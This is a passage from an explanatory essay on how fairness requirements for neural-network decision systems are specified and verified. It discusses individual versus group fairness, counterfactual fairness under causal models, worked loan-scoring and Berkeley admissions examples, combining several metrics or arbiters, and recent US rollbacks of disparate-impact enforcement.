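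Group criteria catch different problems. A requirement of equal average scores would expose the fold that lowered scores by 0.08 in group A and 0.05 in group B. Neither that requirement nor one of equal error rates would expose a system that rejects everyone, because in every group it accepts 0% of people, wrongly rejects all the qualified ones and wrongly accepts nobody. An accuracy requirement would catch that system but miss the fold.

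Eva goes further and argues that group criteria can be enough on their own. Eva's preferred criterion, base rate tracking, requires the difference between two groups' average risk scores to equal the difference between their actual rates of the outcome. If 30% of one group and 20% of another default on loans, their average risk scores should differ by 0.1. This requires no metric for comparing individuals. A tool that predicts similar reoffending rates for men and women would also violate the criterion when women actually reoffend much less.

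The hardest case for this view comes from Dwork and colleagues. A lender deliberately favours a group's worst applicants over its best ones, so that the group builds up a bad record. Swapping their scores leaves the group's average unchanged, so base rate tracking does not detect the practice. Eva replies that error rates would reveal it if it happened often. But swapping only two people would hardly change those rates, while a verifier with a suitable metric could find the pair. Eva's main answer is that there is no principled way to choose the metric. For instance, several models may predict equally well while relying on different features, and each would suggest a different metric. This is a strong practical objection, but if people agreed on a good metric, individual fairness would catch cases that group criteria miss.

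### Whether individual and group fairness conflict

Adding a group criterion is a poor remedy if it contradicts the certificate. Many researchers expect a trade-off, because equalising results between groups can mean treating people with similar records differently. Binns argues that individual and group fairness are compatible in principle, and that the conflict is between people's assumptions about why the groups differ. Each assumption has both an individual and a group version.

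| Why the groups differ | Individual fairness | Group fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Personal choices | Compare the records as they are | Equal calibration |
| Unjust social structures | Adjust the records for group disadvantage | Equal acceptance rates |

Suppose that a college concludes that disadvantage costs members of group A an average of 100 points on a test. It could treat an applicant from group A with 1500 as similar to one from group B with 1600, or it could require equal acceptance rates. Both policies reflect the belief that disadvantage lowered group A's scores. An applicant from group B with 1550 may complain about losing a place to someone from group A with 1500, but after the adjustment the person with 1500 has the stronger record. Similar treatment and equal acceptance rates appear to conflict when someone requires equal rates but compares unadjusted scores, which combines a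 policy that corrects for disadvantage with one that ignores it.

In Binns's example, a bank finds that women have worse repayment records partly because its clerks were more lenient with men about deadlines. The bank could correct the records before comparing individuals, or correct the imbalance between the groups. Either way, some men will object that a less qualified woman got a loan, so choosing individual fairness doesn't avoid that complaint.

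This is convincing as a point about principles, but a shared principle doesn't guarantee that one network can meet both requirements. Suppose everyone agrees on the 100-point adjustment and the groups' average scores differ by 130 points. The adjustment then leaves a gap of 30 points. Equal acceptance rates would probably require the college to accept some people from group A while refusing people from group B whose adjusted records are as good or better. Binns recommends equal rates where disadvantage explains the entire gap and calibration where it explains none, but most real gaps probably lie in between.

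The college also needs to know that the right adjustment is 100 points rather than 50 or 130. That depends on what applicants from group A would have scored without the disadvantage, which is a question about causes.

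## When the specification is a causal model

To say what a disadvantaged applicant would have scored without the disadvantage, someone has to describe how the disadvantage lowers scores. A structural causal model does this with one equation for each feature, which gives the feature's value in terms of other features and unrecorded background factors. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) uses such models to define counterfactual fairness, which requires that a person's score be the same as it would have been if their protected attribute had been different.

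Nobody then has to say how similar two applicants are. The comparison is between an applicant and the same applicant as a member of another group, and the equations determine what the second record contains. (The two approaches can also be combined. *Causal Fair Metric* (2023) derives a similarity metric from a causal model.)

### Computing a counterfactual

The calculation has three steps: infer the background factors from the person's record, change the protected attribute, and recompute every feature that the attribute affects. Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, give the example of a tax authority that uses people's incomes to predict who has committed fraud. They assume that

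income = 0.5 + 0.2 × local + U,

where "local" is 1 for locals and 0 for immigrants, and U stands for everything else that affects income. Bob is a local with an income of 0.9, so his U must be 0.2. If he had been an immigrant with the same U, his income would have been 0.7. The authority's program is counterfactually fair to Bob if it gives him the same probability of fraud at either income.

A record doesn't always determine the background factors exactly. The first step then gives a probability for each possible value, and the general definition compares the resulting probabilities of each prediction y:

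P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a).

Here a is the person's actual protected attribute, x is the rest of the record, and Ŷ_{A←a′} is the prediction after the attribute changes to a′. The equation must hold for every possible record and every a′.

Kusner and colleagues show that a score always meets this standard if it depends only on things that the protected attribute doesn't affect. Computing such a score may require the protected attribute itself. In their example, aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of one race also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that set prices by colour alone would overcharge them. If it also knew each driver's race, it could correct for the difference in taste and estimate aggressiveness better. Its prices could then be counterfactually fair but still fail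 the attribute-flip test, because changing the recorded race without changing the car would change the price.

### What a verifier can prove

In the calculation for neural networks described earlier, the metric was one constraint on the two people x and y. A verifier could replace it with the constraint that y is the counterfactual of x. If the causal equations are linear, this constraint is linear too, and the rest of the calculation can stay the same. A successful proof would then cover every possible applicant, assuming the equations are right.

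*A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (Ceragioli and Primiero, 2025) gives formal rules for proving counterfactual fairness for one person at a time. In its example, a classifier gives a 60% chance of a loan to a married man with a PhD, a test score of 1100, an income of 65,000 and five years' experience. The causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects, treats income and experience as effects of marital status. The proof therefore uses the classifier's output for a divorced man with the same test score and degree but no recorded income or experience. This is also 60%, so the classifier is counterfactually fair to this man for the change from married to divorced.

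The rules check that the second record is a proper counterfactual according to the graph, but the graph is a premise. If someone had left out the arrow from marital status to income, the rules would have accepted a record that kept the old income, and the classifier might have given a different answer. The rules also simplify the third step by ignoring the affected features instead of recomputing them.

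Recomputing the features requires equations as well as arrows, and researchers usually estimate the equations from data. *Learning Counterfactually Fair Models via Improved Generation with Neural Causal Models* (2025) points out that estimation errors can make the computed counterfactuals inconsistent with the causal graph, even if the graph is correct. A proof that treats the fitted equations as exact doesn't account for these errors.

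Some certificates of "causal fairness" involve no causal model. *Perfectly Parallel Fairness Certification of Neural Networks* (Urban, Christakis and colleagues, 2019) presents a sound method for certifying a property with this name. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks Against Group Fairness* (2021) uses the term for an approximate version of attribute-flip fairness. Attribute-flip fairness and fairness defined by a causal model are equivalent if the protected attribute affects none of the other features. This is a strong causal assumption, and it is usually false for race or sex.

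### The loan score under two causal models

The lender's score was 0.5 × income + 0.4 × postcode affluence. Its verdict depended on the metric, and it depends on the causal model as well. Suppose that group membership is recorded as 0 or 1 and has no effect on income. In model 1, it affects where people live:

postcode = U − 0.5 × group.

U runs from 0.5 to 1 and is unrelated to group. Erin belongs to group 0, has an income of 0.6 and lives in a postcode with an affluence of 0.7, so her score is 0.58 and her U is 0.7. If she had belonged to group 1, her postcode's affluence would have been 0.2 and her score 0.38. The score difference is 0.20 for every applicant, so the lender fails if δ is 0.1.

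In model 2, a common cause C determines both features:

group = C
postcode = U − 0.5 × C.

C might be the family someone was born into, which determines both the ethnicity on the application form and where their relatives live. Erin's C is 0 and her U is again 0.7. Changing her group means replacing the first equation with "group = 1" and leaving C unchanged. Her postcode stays at 0.7 and her score at 0.58, so the lender passes the test.

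The records can't show which model is right, and collecting more loan applications wouldn't help. In model 2, C always equals group, so replacing C with group in the second equation gives the equation of model 1. If C is 1 as often in model 2 as group is 1 in model 1, and U has the same distribution in both, then each combination of group, income and postcode is as common in one model as in the other.

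If the lender accepts model 1, it can fix the problem by adding 0.2 × group to the score. This exactly cancels group's effect on the score through postcode, so the new score is counterfactually fair under model 1. But under model 2, changing someone's group now raises their score by 0.2, so the new score fails.

An experiment that randomly changed people's group could distinguish the two models, because it would change their postcodes only if model 1 were right. Nobody can run that experiment, and even if someone could, it wouldn't settle every question about individuals. Kusner and colleagues warn that structural equations are in general unfalsifiable, even with experimental data on every variable.

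To see why, suppose that U is equally likely to take any value from 0.5 to 1, and compare model 1 with a reversed model in which postcode is U for people in group 0 and 1 − U for people in group 1. In both models, the postcodes of group 1 are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5. Even a randomised experiment would give the same results under both, because it would show each person's postcode in only one group. But if someone in group 0 with a postcode of 1 had been in group 1, their postcode would have been 0.5 under model 1 and 0 under the reversed model. The largest change in score is 0.20 under model 1 and 0.40 under the reversed model, so with δ at 0.25 the lender would pass only under model 1. The reversed model is far-fetched, but so is the assumption in model 1 that everyone's postcode would fall by the same amount, and the experiment couldn't rule out either.

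### Which causal paths are acceptable

People who agree on the equations may still disagree about whether the lender is fair. Someone might accept model 1 but think it acceptable for a lender to consider where people live, whatever the reason they live there. On this view, the path from group through postcode to the score is acceptable, so we would leave Erin's postcode at 0.7 when changing her group, and the lender would pass.

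Someone else might accept model 2 but object that C should be protected too. If being born into a certain family determines both a person's ethnicity and their postcode, it seems odd to protect only the ethnicity. Kusner and colleagues say the causes of a protected attribute should typically be protected as well. For example, anyone who protects race should also protect the mother's race. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, stresses that the definition doesn't require this, because choosing the protected attributes is a value judgement.

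| What causes the postcode gap | Moral judgement | Change in score | Result if δ is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group (model 1) | The path through postcode is unacceptable | 0.20 | Refuted |
| Group (model 1) | The path through postcode is acceptable | 0 | Certified |
| Common cause C (model 2) | Only group is protected | 0 | Certified |
| Common cause C (model 2) | Group and C are both protected | 0.20 | Refuted |

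Someone who wants the lender to pass or to fail can therefore get that result by disputing either the facts or the values.

Path-specific standards allow some causal paths and forbid others. *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) describes them as letting institutions decide which paths are admissible. *Toward Individual Fairness Without Centralized Data* (2026) refers to "policy-accepted mediators", meaning features through which policy allows a protected attribute to affect a decision. In both descriptions, the decision about which paths to allow comes from outside the mathematics.

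The best-known case is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, which *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) also discusses. The university admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, but within departments the rates were about equal or slightly favoured women. The overall gap arose because women more often applied to departments with many applicants per place. If choice of department is an acceptable path from sex to admission, the figures show little sign of unfairness to women. If it isn't, perhaps because schools steer girls away from mathematics, equal rates within each department aren't enough to establish fairness.

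Counterfactual fairness in its basic form forbids every causal path from the protected attribute to the decision. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves that, if nothing unrecorded affects both the applicants' sex and the other variables, a counterfactually fair process must admit equal proportions of men and women overall. Berkeley would fail this test even if every department ignored sex.

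### How much an unknown cause could matter

In reality, the postcode gap probably has several causes. Suppose that group membership causes a part a of the gap of 0.5 and C causes the rest:

postcode = U − a × group − (0.5 − a) × C.

C still equals group in every record, so the data are the same for every value of a. Changing the group alone moves the score by 0.4a, so the lender passes at a δ of 0.1 if a is at most 0.25. A verifier could prove this. Experts would then have to judge whether group membership could plausibly cause more than half of the gap.

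This is a simple sensitivity analysis, in which researchers calculate how strong an unknown cause would have to be to overturn a conclusion. Statisticians developed the technique during the debate over whether smoking causes lung cancer. Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, apply it to the prediction of law students' first-year grades from their college grades and admission test scores. (Confounding occurs when a common cause affects two variables, and it is unmeasured if nobody has recorded that cause.)

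Kilbertus and colleagues use a causal model in which race can affect college grades and test scores, and grades can affect test scores. The model assumes that the unexplained parts of a student's grades and test score are unrelated, which could be wrong if, for instance, private tutoring raises both. They build a predictor that is counterfactually fair under this model. They then assume that the unexplained parts have a correlation of p, recompute the counterfactuals, and measure how much the predictions change when a student's race changes. Because p can't be determined from the data, they try a range of values.

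The measured unfairness jumped as soon as p moved away from 0, rose only slowly between 0.1 and 0.9, and climbed again above 0.9. Negative correlations increased it less than positive ones. Kilbertus and colleagues suspect that a slightly wrong model caused the initial jump and that numerical instability caused the final rise, so neither is good evidence about confounding. They found a similar pattern in a 2014 survey of staff in the UK's National Health Service, where they predicted people's health from their satisfaction with their job, manager and organisation.

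In both datasets, the fair predictor's unfairness stayed below that of two ordinary predictors, one that used race and one that didn't. But unfairness was measured differently for the two kinds of predictor. For the fair predictor, it is how much a person's prediction changes when their race changes, and for the ordinary predictors, it is how far their predictions are from the fair predictor's.

The measure is also an average of squared differences. An average of 0.01 could mean that everyone's prediction changes by 0.1, or that 99% of predictions stay the same and the other 1% change by 1. A verifier that checks every person would treat these cases differently. *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (2023) later derived upper and lower bounds on the effects along different causal paths when some common causes may be unrecorded.

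### Fairness under several models

A lender could try to be fair under all the plausible causal models instead of choosing one. For the loan score, exact fairness under both models 1 and 2 would mean ignoring postcode, because a score that includes postcode must be corrected for group to be fair under model 1 and left uncorrected to be fair under model 2.

*When Worlds Collide* (Russell, Kusner and colleagues, 2017) shows that fairness becomes harder to satisfy as the number of causal models grows, because each model adds its own requirements. If every possible model is included, the only classifiers that are fair under all of them give everybody the same answer. The paper therefore proposes approximate fairness, which lets a person's score differ from its counterfactual by up to a fixed amount in each model. When a model gives only probabilities for the counterfactual, the difference must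 stay within that amount with at least a chosen probability.

If the lender adds 0.1 × group to the loan score instead of 0.2 × group, changing from group 0 to group 1 lowers the score by 0.1 under model 1 and raises it by 0.1 under model 2. The lender can then keep using postcode and pass under both models with δ at 0.1. But it has to explicitly give one group extra points, which is illegal in some settings and would fail an attribute-flip test that allowed no difference in scores.

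Russell and colleagues tested the idea on the same law school data, for which Kusner and colleagues had proposed two causal models. One assumes that a hidden quality, the student's knowledge, affects college grades, test scores and first-year grades. The other uses the part of college grades and test scores that race and sex don't explain. In Kusner and colleagues' study, the typical error in predicting first-year grades was 0.929 with the first model and 0.918 with the second, compared with 0.873 for a predictor that used everything, including race and sex. Accuracy therefore gives little reason to prefer either model.

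The new method trains one predictor with a penalty for unfairness under each causal model. As Russell and colleagues tightened the limit on differences, the law school predictions became less accurate. On the COMPAS reoffending data, with two other causal models, the method did clearly better than a constant prediction even under strict limits. But they required the limit to hold for only 95% of people, so a verifier could still find counterexamples among the rest.

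They also considered averaging over the models, weighted by how likely each one is, but rejected it. The averaged prediction could be very unfair under one model, or even all of them, and a regulator might want a bound on the worst case. *Pooling of Causal Models under Counterfactual Fairness via Causal Judgement Aggregation* (2018) instead combines the causal judgements of several experts.

This assumes that someone can list the plausible models. Ten features allow about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ causal graphs, so Valério and colleagues use a program to find graphs that fit the data. The program can rule out many graphs, but several often fit the data equally well. For example, if A affects C only through B, the data look the same as if C affected A only through B, or as if B affected both. Valério and colleagues therefore calculate a person's counterfactual under every remaining graph and report how much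 the scores vary.

In a test with artificial data, the program started with no information about the causes, and the scores from a simple classifier had an average variance of 0.0126 across the graphs. Adding the assumption that the protected attribute came before the other two features reduced the variance to 0.0006. Also ruling out any direct effect of the attribute on one of the features reduced it to 0.0001, and fewer decisions changed with the attribute. So a stable result may show only that the assumptions were strong, since a false assumption can make the answer as stable as a true one.

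Newer tools automate more of the process. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) uses a language model to write the counterfactual records and instructs it to change only features that the protected attribute could plausibly affect. It checks the results against a causal graph that another program learned from the data, but cautions that this graph may be wrong.

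### Whether counterfactual fairness adds anything to equal rates

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that the causal model is mostly unnecessary. Demographic parity requires scores to have the same distribution in every group. Checking it requires no causal model, so if it were equivalent to counterfactual fairness, most of the difficulties above would disappear.

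They first prove that a counterfactually fair predictor satisfies demographic parity. The proof assumes that the background factors are unrelated to the protected attribute. This assumption holds in model 1 but not in model 2, where the background factor C determines the group. The original loan score is counterfactually fair under model 2, yet the average score is 0.2 lower in group 1 if incomes are the same. Silva accepts this half of the argument only for the simplest kind of causal model.

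In the other direction, Rosenblatt and Witter prove that any predictor with demographic parity can be turned into a counterfactually fair one. In their proof, they define the background factor to be the prediction itself. Since changing the protected attribute doesn't change background factors, it doesn't change the prediction either. They acknowledge that the result can fail if someone else has already specified the causal model, and say they are considering a case where they can build their own.

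Silva, who helped to introduce counterfactual fairness, replies that labelling a number a background factor doesn't make it a real cause. For example, adding 0.2 × group to the loan score gives both groups the same distribution of scores, again if incomes are the same, so the new score satisfies demographic parity. It is also counterfactually fair under model 1, but not under the reversed model, where the person in group 0 with a postcode of 1 gets 0.4 points for postcode but would have got 0 for postcode plus the added 0.2 in group 1. Silva's own counterexample shows the same thing with bell-shaped distributions. The data show how each group's features are distributed, but not how a person's position in one group relates to the position they would have had in the other.

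Silva is right about the definition, but Rosenblatt and Witter's proof is a useful warning for anyone who relies on certificates. If a lender can choose its own causal model, and nobody checks that the background factors correspond to anything real, the lender can get a certificate of counterfactual fairness for any score that satisfies demographic parity.

*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) gives a more limited equivalence. Under one stated causal model, counterfactual fairness is equivalent to demographic parity among people who share the value of a variable calculated from their records. This result also depends on whether a person's luck stays the same in the counterfactual. Suppose a distracting neighbour kept a student from finishing some homework. In the proof, the counterfactual student's luck is drawn again, so that student may have a quieter neighbour,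 whereas the calculation for Bob kept all background factors the same.

### Whether race and sex are causes

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann raise the more basic objection that race and sex should not be treated as causes of features such as postcode or choice of department. Causal diagrams assume modularity, meaning that each arrow stands for a separate mechanism that could change while the others stay the same. They argue that social categories don't satisfy this assumption.

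Hu and Kohler-Hausmann compare sex with being Catholic. Mass and the papacy are constitutive of Catholicism, meaning that they are part of what it is and not effects of it. If a diagram showed being Catholic as a cause of attending Sunday Mass and believing that the Pope is infallible, modularity would imply that Catholicism would still be the same thing, with all its other effects, if all Catholics went to synagogue on Saturdays instead. Similarly, they think that the tendency of men to apply to mathematics departments is part of what sex means in our society.

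They also argue that discrimination is a special kind of wrong only because of these social patterns. An admissions officer who rejected people with attached earlobes would be acting irrationally and perhaps unkindly. But earlobes have no wider social significance, so rejecting people for them would not be wrong in the way sex discrimination is. If we separate sex from all its supposed effects, it has no more social significance than earlobes, and it is hard to explain why its direct effect on admissions is especially objectionable.

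For the loan score, this would mean that living in poorer areas may be part of what it is to belong to group 1. There might then be no fact about what Erin's postcode would have been if she had belonged to group 1 and everything else about her had stayed the same.

Kusner and colleagues anticipated part of this debate. They consider it counterproductive to deny that race and sex can be causes. In their view, changing someone's race in a model is shorthand for many more specific changes, each of which may be possible even if nobody could make them all at once. For example, researchers can put randomly chosen names on job applications to change the race that an employer perceives. Silva also dismisses the argument that race can't be a cause because no single intervention controls all its aspects.

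These replies rebut the claim that nobody can manipulate race, but Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's argument doesn't depend on that claim. They agree that we can tell a decision-maker that a candidate is a Catholic who never attends Mass. But they argue that this doesn't isolate the effect of Catholicism from that of attending Mass, because the decision-maker's idea of a Catholic still comes from a world in which Catholics attend Mass.

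A better reply may be that a fairness test changes one applicant's group but leaves society, and so the meaning of the group, unchanged. This is plausible when the test changes only the name on a job application. It is less convincing when the test also recomputes where the applicant grew up, went to school and now lives, because it is unclear which of these could change while she remained the same person.

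A regulator could also use model 1 without claiming that it describes a real alternative life. It could decide that lenders should add 0.5 to the postcode affluence of applicants from group 1 before comparing them with others. The verifier's calculation would be the same, but the regulator would have to defend the 0.5 as a policy.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would replace causal diagrams with constitutive ones, which show the social practices and beliefs that make up a category. They see these as a basis for debating which treatment is wrong. Constitutive diagrams might improve that debate, but they have no equations for producing a second record, so a verifier would have nothing to compare the applicant with.

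### Errors of fact and disputes of value

Some mistakes in a causal model are easy to find. Model 1 implies that average postcode affluence differs by 0.5 between the groups. If the records show a difference of 0.3, the model is wrong, and people with opposite views about lending should be able to agree on that. Kusner and colleagues recommend treating assumptions that can't be tested this way as conjecture, open to revision if someone measures a previously hidden variable. If a new survey recorded C and found some people whose group and C differed, the results would help distinguish model 1 from model 2.

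The choice between model 1 and the reversed model is also about facts, if there are facts about what would have happened to particular people. But no survey or experiment can settle it, so interests and values may influence the choice. A lender that wants to keep its score would favour model 2, and its critics would favour model 1. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) defends causal models on the ground that they make people's assumptions explicit. This is an advantage over a metric that assigns a distance of 0.3 with no stated reason, because critics can at least see which arrow they reject.

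Better data wouldn't settle whether to protect C or whether postcode is an acceptable path, because these are disputes about values. Silva describes another dispute that would remain even if everyone accepted the same causal model. A business owner may be more likely to default because customers are prejudiced against the owner's ethnic group. A counterfactually fair prediction excludes this added risk, but the owner could still end up in debt because of the prejudice. The bank might say that refusing the loan is kinder. Silva replies that this assumes the applicant must bear most of the cost of failure, and suggests that governments or charities could share the risk. A good causal model could help estimate how many of these loans would fail, but borrowers, banks and taxpayers would still have to agree on who should pay for the losses.

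## Ways to make a fairness specification less arbitrary

When people can't agree on a metric, a regulator could require a lender to pass under every metric that has serious support, rather than pick one person's metric.

### Certifying under several metrics

Suppose one adviser proposes the metric d₁ and another proposes d₂. The lender's scores must then satisfy the Lipschitz condition twice:

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ d₁(x, y) and |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ d₂(x, y).

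A number is no larger than either of two others exactly when it is no larger than the smaller of them, so this is the same as

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ min(d₁(x, y), d₂(x, y)).

In the ε-δ version, two people now count as similar if either adviser considers them similar. The existing verification method can check this with one run per metric, because the separate certificates together give the same guarantee.

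The real price is in the scores. With ε at 0.05 and δ at 0.1, the loan score passed when income and postcode both counted towards similarity and failed when only income did. Let b be the weight of postcode in the lender's formula, which was 0.4. Under the income-only metric, the largest difference in score is

0.5 × 0.05 + b = 0.025 + b,

so b can be at most 0.075. With that weight, the lender also passes easily under the other metric, where the largest difference is about 0.029.

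If the income scale runs from zero to $200,000, living in the richest postcode instead of the poorest used to be worth as much as an extra $160,000 of income, and is now worth $30,000. If postcode helps predict repayment, the lender has lost most of that information.

The lender could also cheat by shrinking its scores, which worked in Shah's test. Here, it could pass by multiplying every score by 0.235 and lowering the cut-off to match. To prevent this, the regulator has to specify what the scores mean, for instance by requiring them to match actual repayment rates.

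Each further metric can restrict the score more. Suppose a third adviser wants to add 0.2 to one group's incomes before comparing applicants. Similar applicants may then have recorded incomes 0.25 apart, and the new score fails again because their scores can differ by up to about 0.129. To pass under all three metrics while keeping the weight of postcode at 0.075, the lender has to cut the weight of income from 0.5 to 0.385.

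If the advisers disagree completely, satisfying all of them leaves almost no room for applicants' scores to differ. Suppose one adviser thinks that only income should count and another thinks that only postcode should. For any two applicants, Frank and Grace, imagine a third with Frank's income and Grace's postcode. This applicant is at distance 0 from Frank according to the first adviser and at distance 0 from Grace according to the second. Under the Lipschitz condition, all three must therefore have the same chance of a loan, and since Frank and Grace could be any two applicants, everyone must have the same chance. The ε-δ version lets the score change by 0.1 between Frank and the imaginary applicant and by another 0.1 between that applicant and Grace, so no two applicants' scores can differ by more than 0.2. Requiring fairness under every causal model similarly led to constant predictions.

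A regulator could avoid this problem by publishing the results under many metrics but not requiring a pass under all of them. The original loan score passes under any metric that gives postcode at least 27% of the weight of income. One run of the verifier at 27% proves this, because a higher weight leaves fewer pairs of applicants who count as similar. People who disagree about the metric could then check the results against their own standards, without having to trust the regulator's choice. Someone who would give postcode half the weight of income could see that the lender meets their standard, and someone who would ignore postcode could see that the certificate doesn't cover theirs.

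### Merging the judgements of several arbiters

Ilvento suggests resolving small disagreements between arbiters by taking the smallest distance, a rule called "minmerge". For example, two arbiters might rank people in the same order of similarity to a reference person but give slightly different numbers. Ilvento uses the opposite rule, "maxmerge", which takes the largest distance, to combine one arbiter's answers about several reference people.

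When arbiters disagree, maxmerge weakens the protection because it counts two people as similar only if every arbiter does. In the loan example, merging the income-only metric with the one that also counts postcode produces the second metric, so the lender passes without changing anything. Any single arbiter can remove protection for a pair of applicants under maxmerge, whereas under minmerge any single arbiter can add it. The choice between the rules can matter more than the distances themselves.

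Minmerge also handles careless answers badly. Suppose each arbiter has a 1% chance of mistakenly calling two very different people similar. With one arbiter, 1% of such pairs get protection they shouldn't have, but with 100 arbiters who make mistakes independently, 63% do. Averaging handles random mistakes much better, but not differences in values.

Lerner and colleagues tried another way to combine people's answers about online comments. They trained a separate model on each demographic group's answers and gave the models equal weight, so that larger groups of annotators had no more influence than smaller ones. The combined models predicted the judgements of people in overlapping groups better than a single model in which every answer counted equally. This is a reasonable way to stop a majority from outweighing everyone else, although someone has to decide which groups get a model.

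When arbiters strongly disagree, Ilvento proposes that they discuss the disagreement, perhaps with outsiders, rather than let a formula settle it. Arbiters may disagree because some know more about the field, because the system displayed the data badly, or because society has no shared view. In the last case, Ilvento suggests that procedural fairness may be a better aim than a standard for outcomes. That could mean a right to appeal to a human, which no verifier has to certify.

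Ilvento would worry about any system that never found disagreement, and hopes that people will agree more readily about specific cases than about hypothetical ones or group statistics. This hope is plausible but mostly untested. In the studies of defendants and comments, people answered alone, so the results measure how much they disagreed before any discussion and give little evidence of how much they would disagree afterwards.

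Someone also has to choose the arbiters. Ilvento leaves open whether historically disadvantaged groups should select some of them and whether candidates should have to pass a test for bias, but points out that the choice needn't be permanent if each arbiter has a separate metric. If the regulator uses minmerge and the network stays the same, adding an arbiter requires only one more run of the verifier, and dropping one requires none because the remaining certificates still hold.

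### Showing people the counterexamples

Another procedure starts with a rough metric and uses the verifier to find cases worth arguing about. If the verifier returns a counterexample, a panel looks at the two people. If the panel thinks the difference in treatment is unfair, the lender changes its network. If the panel thinks it is fair, the regulator changes the metric so that the pair no longer counts as similar. After either change, the verifier runs again.

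With the income-only metric, the verifier might return an applicant with an income of 0.55 in the richest postcode, who scores 0.675, and one with an income of 0.5 in the poorest, who scores 0.25. Suppose the panel says these applicants really are different because of where they live. The regulator must then decide how large a gap in postcode affluence makes people different. Call this gap g, so that similar applicants have incomes at most 0.05 apart and postcodes at most g apart. The largest difference in score between similar applicants is 0.025 + 0.4g, which stays within 0.1 if g is at most 0.1875.

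The panel therefore only has to decide whether two applicants with nearly equal incomes and postcodes 0.19 apart should count as similar, rather than agree on g. If they shouldn't, and no pair with a wider gap should either, the lender passes. The main attraction of this procedure is that people judge only the few pairs that affect the verdict, instead of thousands that mostly don't.

But the verifier only returns pairs that the metric already counts as similar, so the panel never sees the pairs that a bad metric leaves out. The panel can loosen the specification by excusing a pair, but nothing in the procedure prompts the panel to tighten it. A regulator could start with a deliberately strict metric, or also show the panel pairs that the metric narrowly excludes and that get very different scores.

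The lender's network also determines which questions the panel considers. If the panel excuses that network's counterexamples for several rounds, the metric may match the network's behavior more closely than anyone's idea of fairness. Using counterexamples from several competing lenders would help, as would keeping the lender from choosing the panel.

Nobody seems to have published a test of the whole procedure. The closest work that Lerner and colleagues describe is Dorner and colleagues' work on toxic comments. Its model, trained on people's answers, can supply constraints for a toxicity filter, so judgements about machine-made cases did shape a specification. But the pairs came from a text generator, not from failures a verifier had found, and nobody showed the same people a new filter's failures to see whether the disagreements shrank.

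### Letting a public body set the metric

Dwork and colleagues did not intend companies to write their own metrics. In their framework, a trusted party holds people's data, and the company that wants to classify them (the "vendor") specifies only what it would gain from each decision. They hope that with a public metric open to "continual refinement", an absolute guarantee of fairness "frees the vendor from regulatory concerns". A public metric would at least stop a lender from trying several metrics and announcing the one it passes.

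They also consider letting each user choose which attributes count, perhaps by picking from a menu of metrics, and ask whether it makes sense to apply different metrics to different people. Combining these choices with minmerge would not work, because a single user who said that nothing should count would be at distance 0 from everyone. The Lipschitz condition would then require the lender to give everyone the same chance of a loan.

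The hope of freeing the vendor from regulatory concerns depends on regulators caring about the same thing as the certificate, and they often care about groups. Dwork and colleagues prove how far apart two groups' approval rates can be when a system satisfies their condition. The limit is the earthmover distance, which is the smallest average distance that you would have to move one group's members to make the group look like the other. (The theorem gives this exact limit for metrics that never exceed 1.)

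Suppose the distance between two applicants is the larger of their gaps in income and postcode affluence. If two groups have the same incomes but one lives in postcodes that are 0.5 less affluent, averaging 0.25 against 0.75, the earthmover distance between the groups is 0.5. A lender that used postcode affluence as the chance of approval would satisfy the individual fairness condition for every pair of applicants, while approving 75% of one group and 25% of the other.

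No regulator appears to have published a similarity metric for loans or jobs. US discrimination law has mostly used two other tests, disparate treatment and disparate impact. Disparate treatment means intentional discrimination, and its closest mathematical counterpart is attribute-flip fairness. Disparate impact means that a policy that looks neutral has a statistically significant effect on a protected group. The Supreme Court first recognised this theory in 1971, according to Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability*.

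*DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) describes how disparate impact claims against employers traditionally worked. Plaintiffs had to show that a specific policy caused a significant statistical disparity. The employer could reply that the policy served a legitimate business purpose, but the plaintiffs could still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative existed.

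None of these steps requires a distance between two people. For the loan score, they would start with the 0.2 gap in average score between the two groups, whose postcodes differ by 0.5. The lender would argue that postcode predicts repayment. Its critics could point to the formula with a postcode weight of 0.075, which reduces the gap to about 0.04, and a court would have to decide whether that formula serves the lender well enough. Certifying under several metrics could therefore produce useful evidence, even though the legal test doesn't use a metric.

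However, the federal government has largely abandoned this test. In April 2025, President Trump signed an order aimed at ending disparate-impact liability as far as possible. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025), he directed all agencies to give its enforcement low priority and the Attorney General to repeal or amend the relevant Title VI rules on racial discrimination in federally funded programmes.

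The main change for lenders came from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which removed the disparate impact test from its credit discrimination rules effective July 21, 2026 (Cooley, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*). The deleted passage dated from 1977, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, a critical account from a consumer advocacy group. The Education Department dropped its own disparate impact rule in July (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). In August, Berry (2026) reported that the Federal Trade Commission had stopped enforcing disparate impact claims (*FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*). The health department also ended its version, and KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) discusses what this may mean for racial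 disparities in health.

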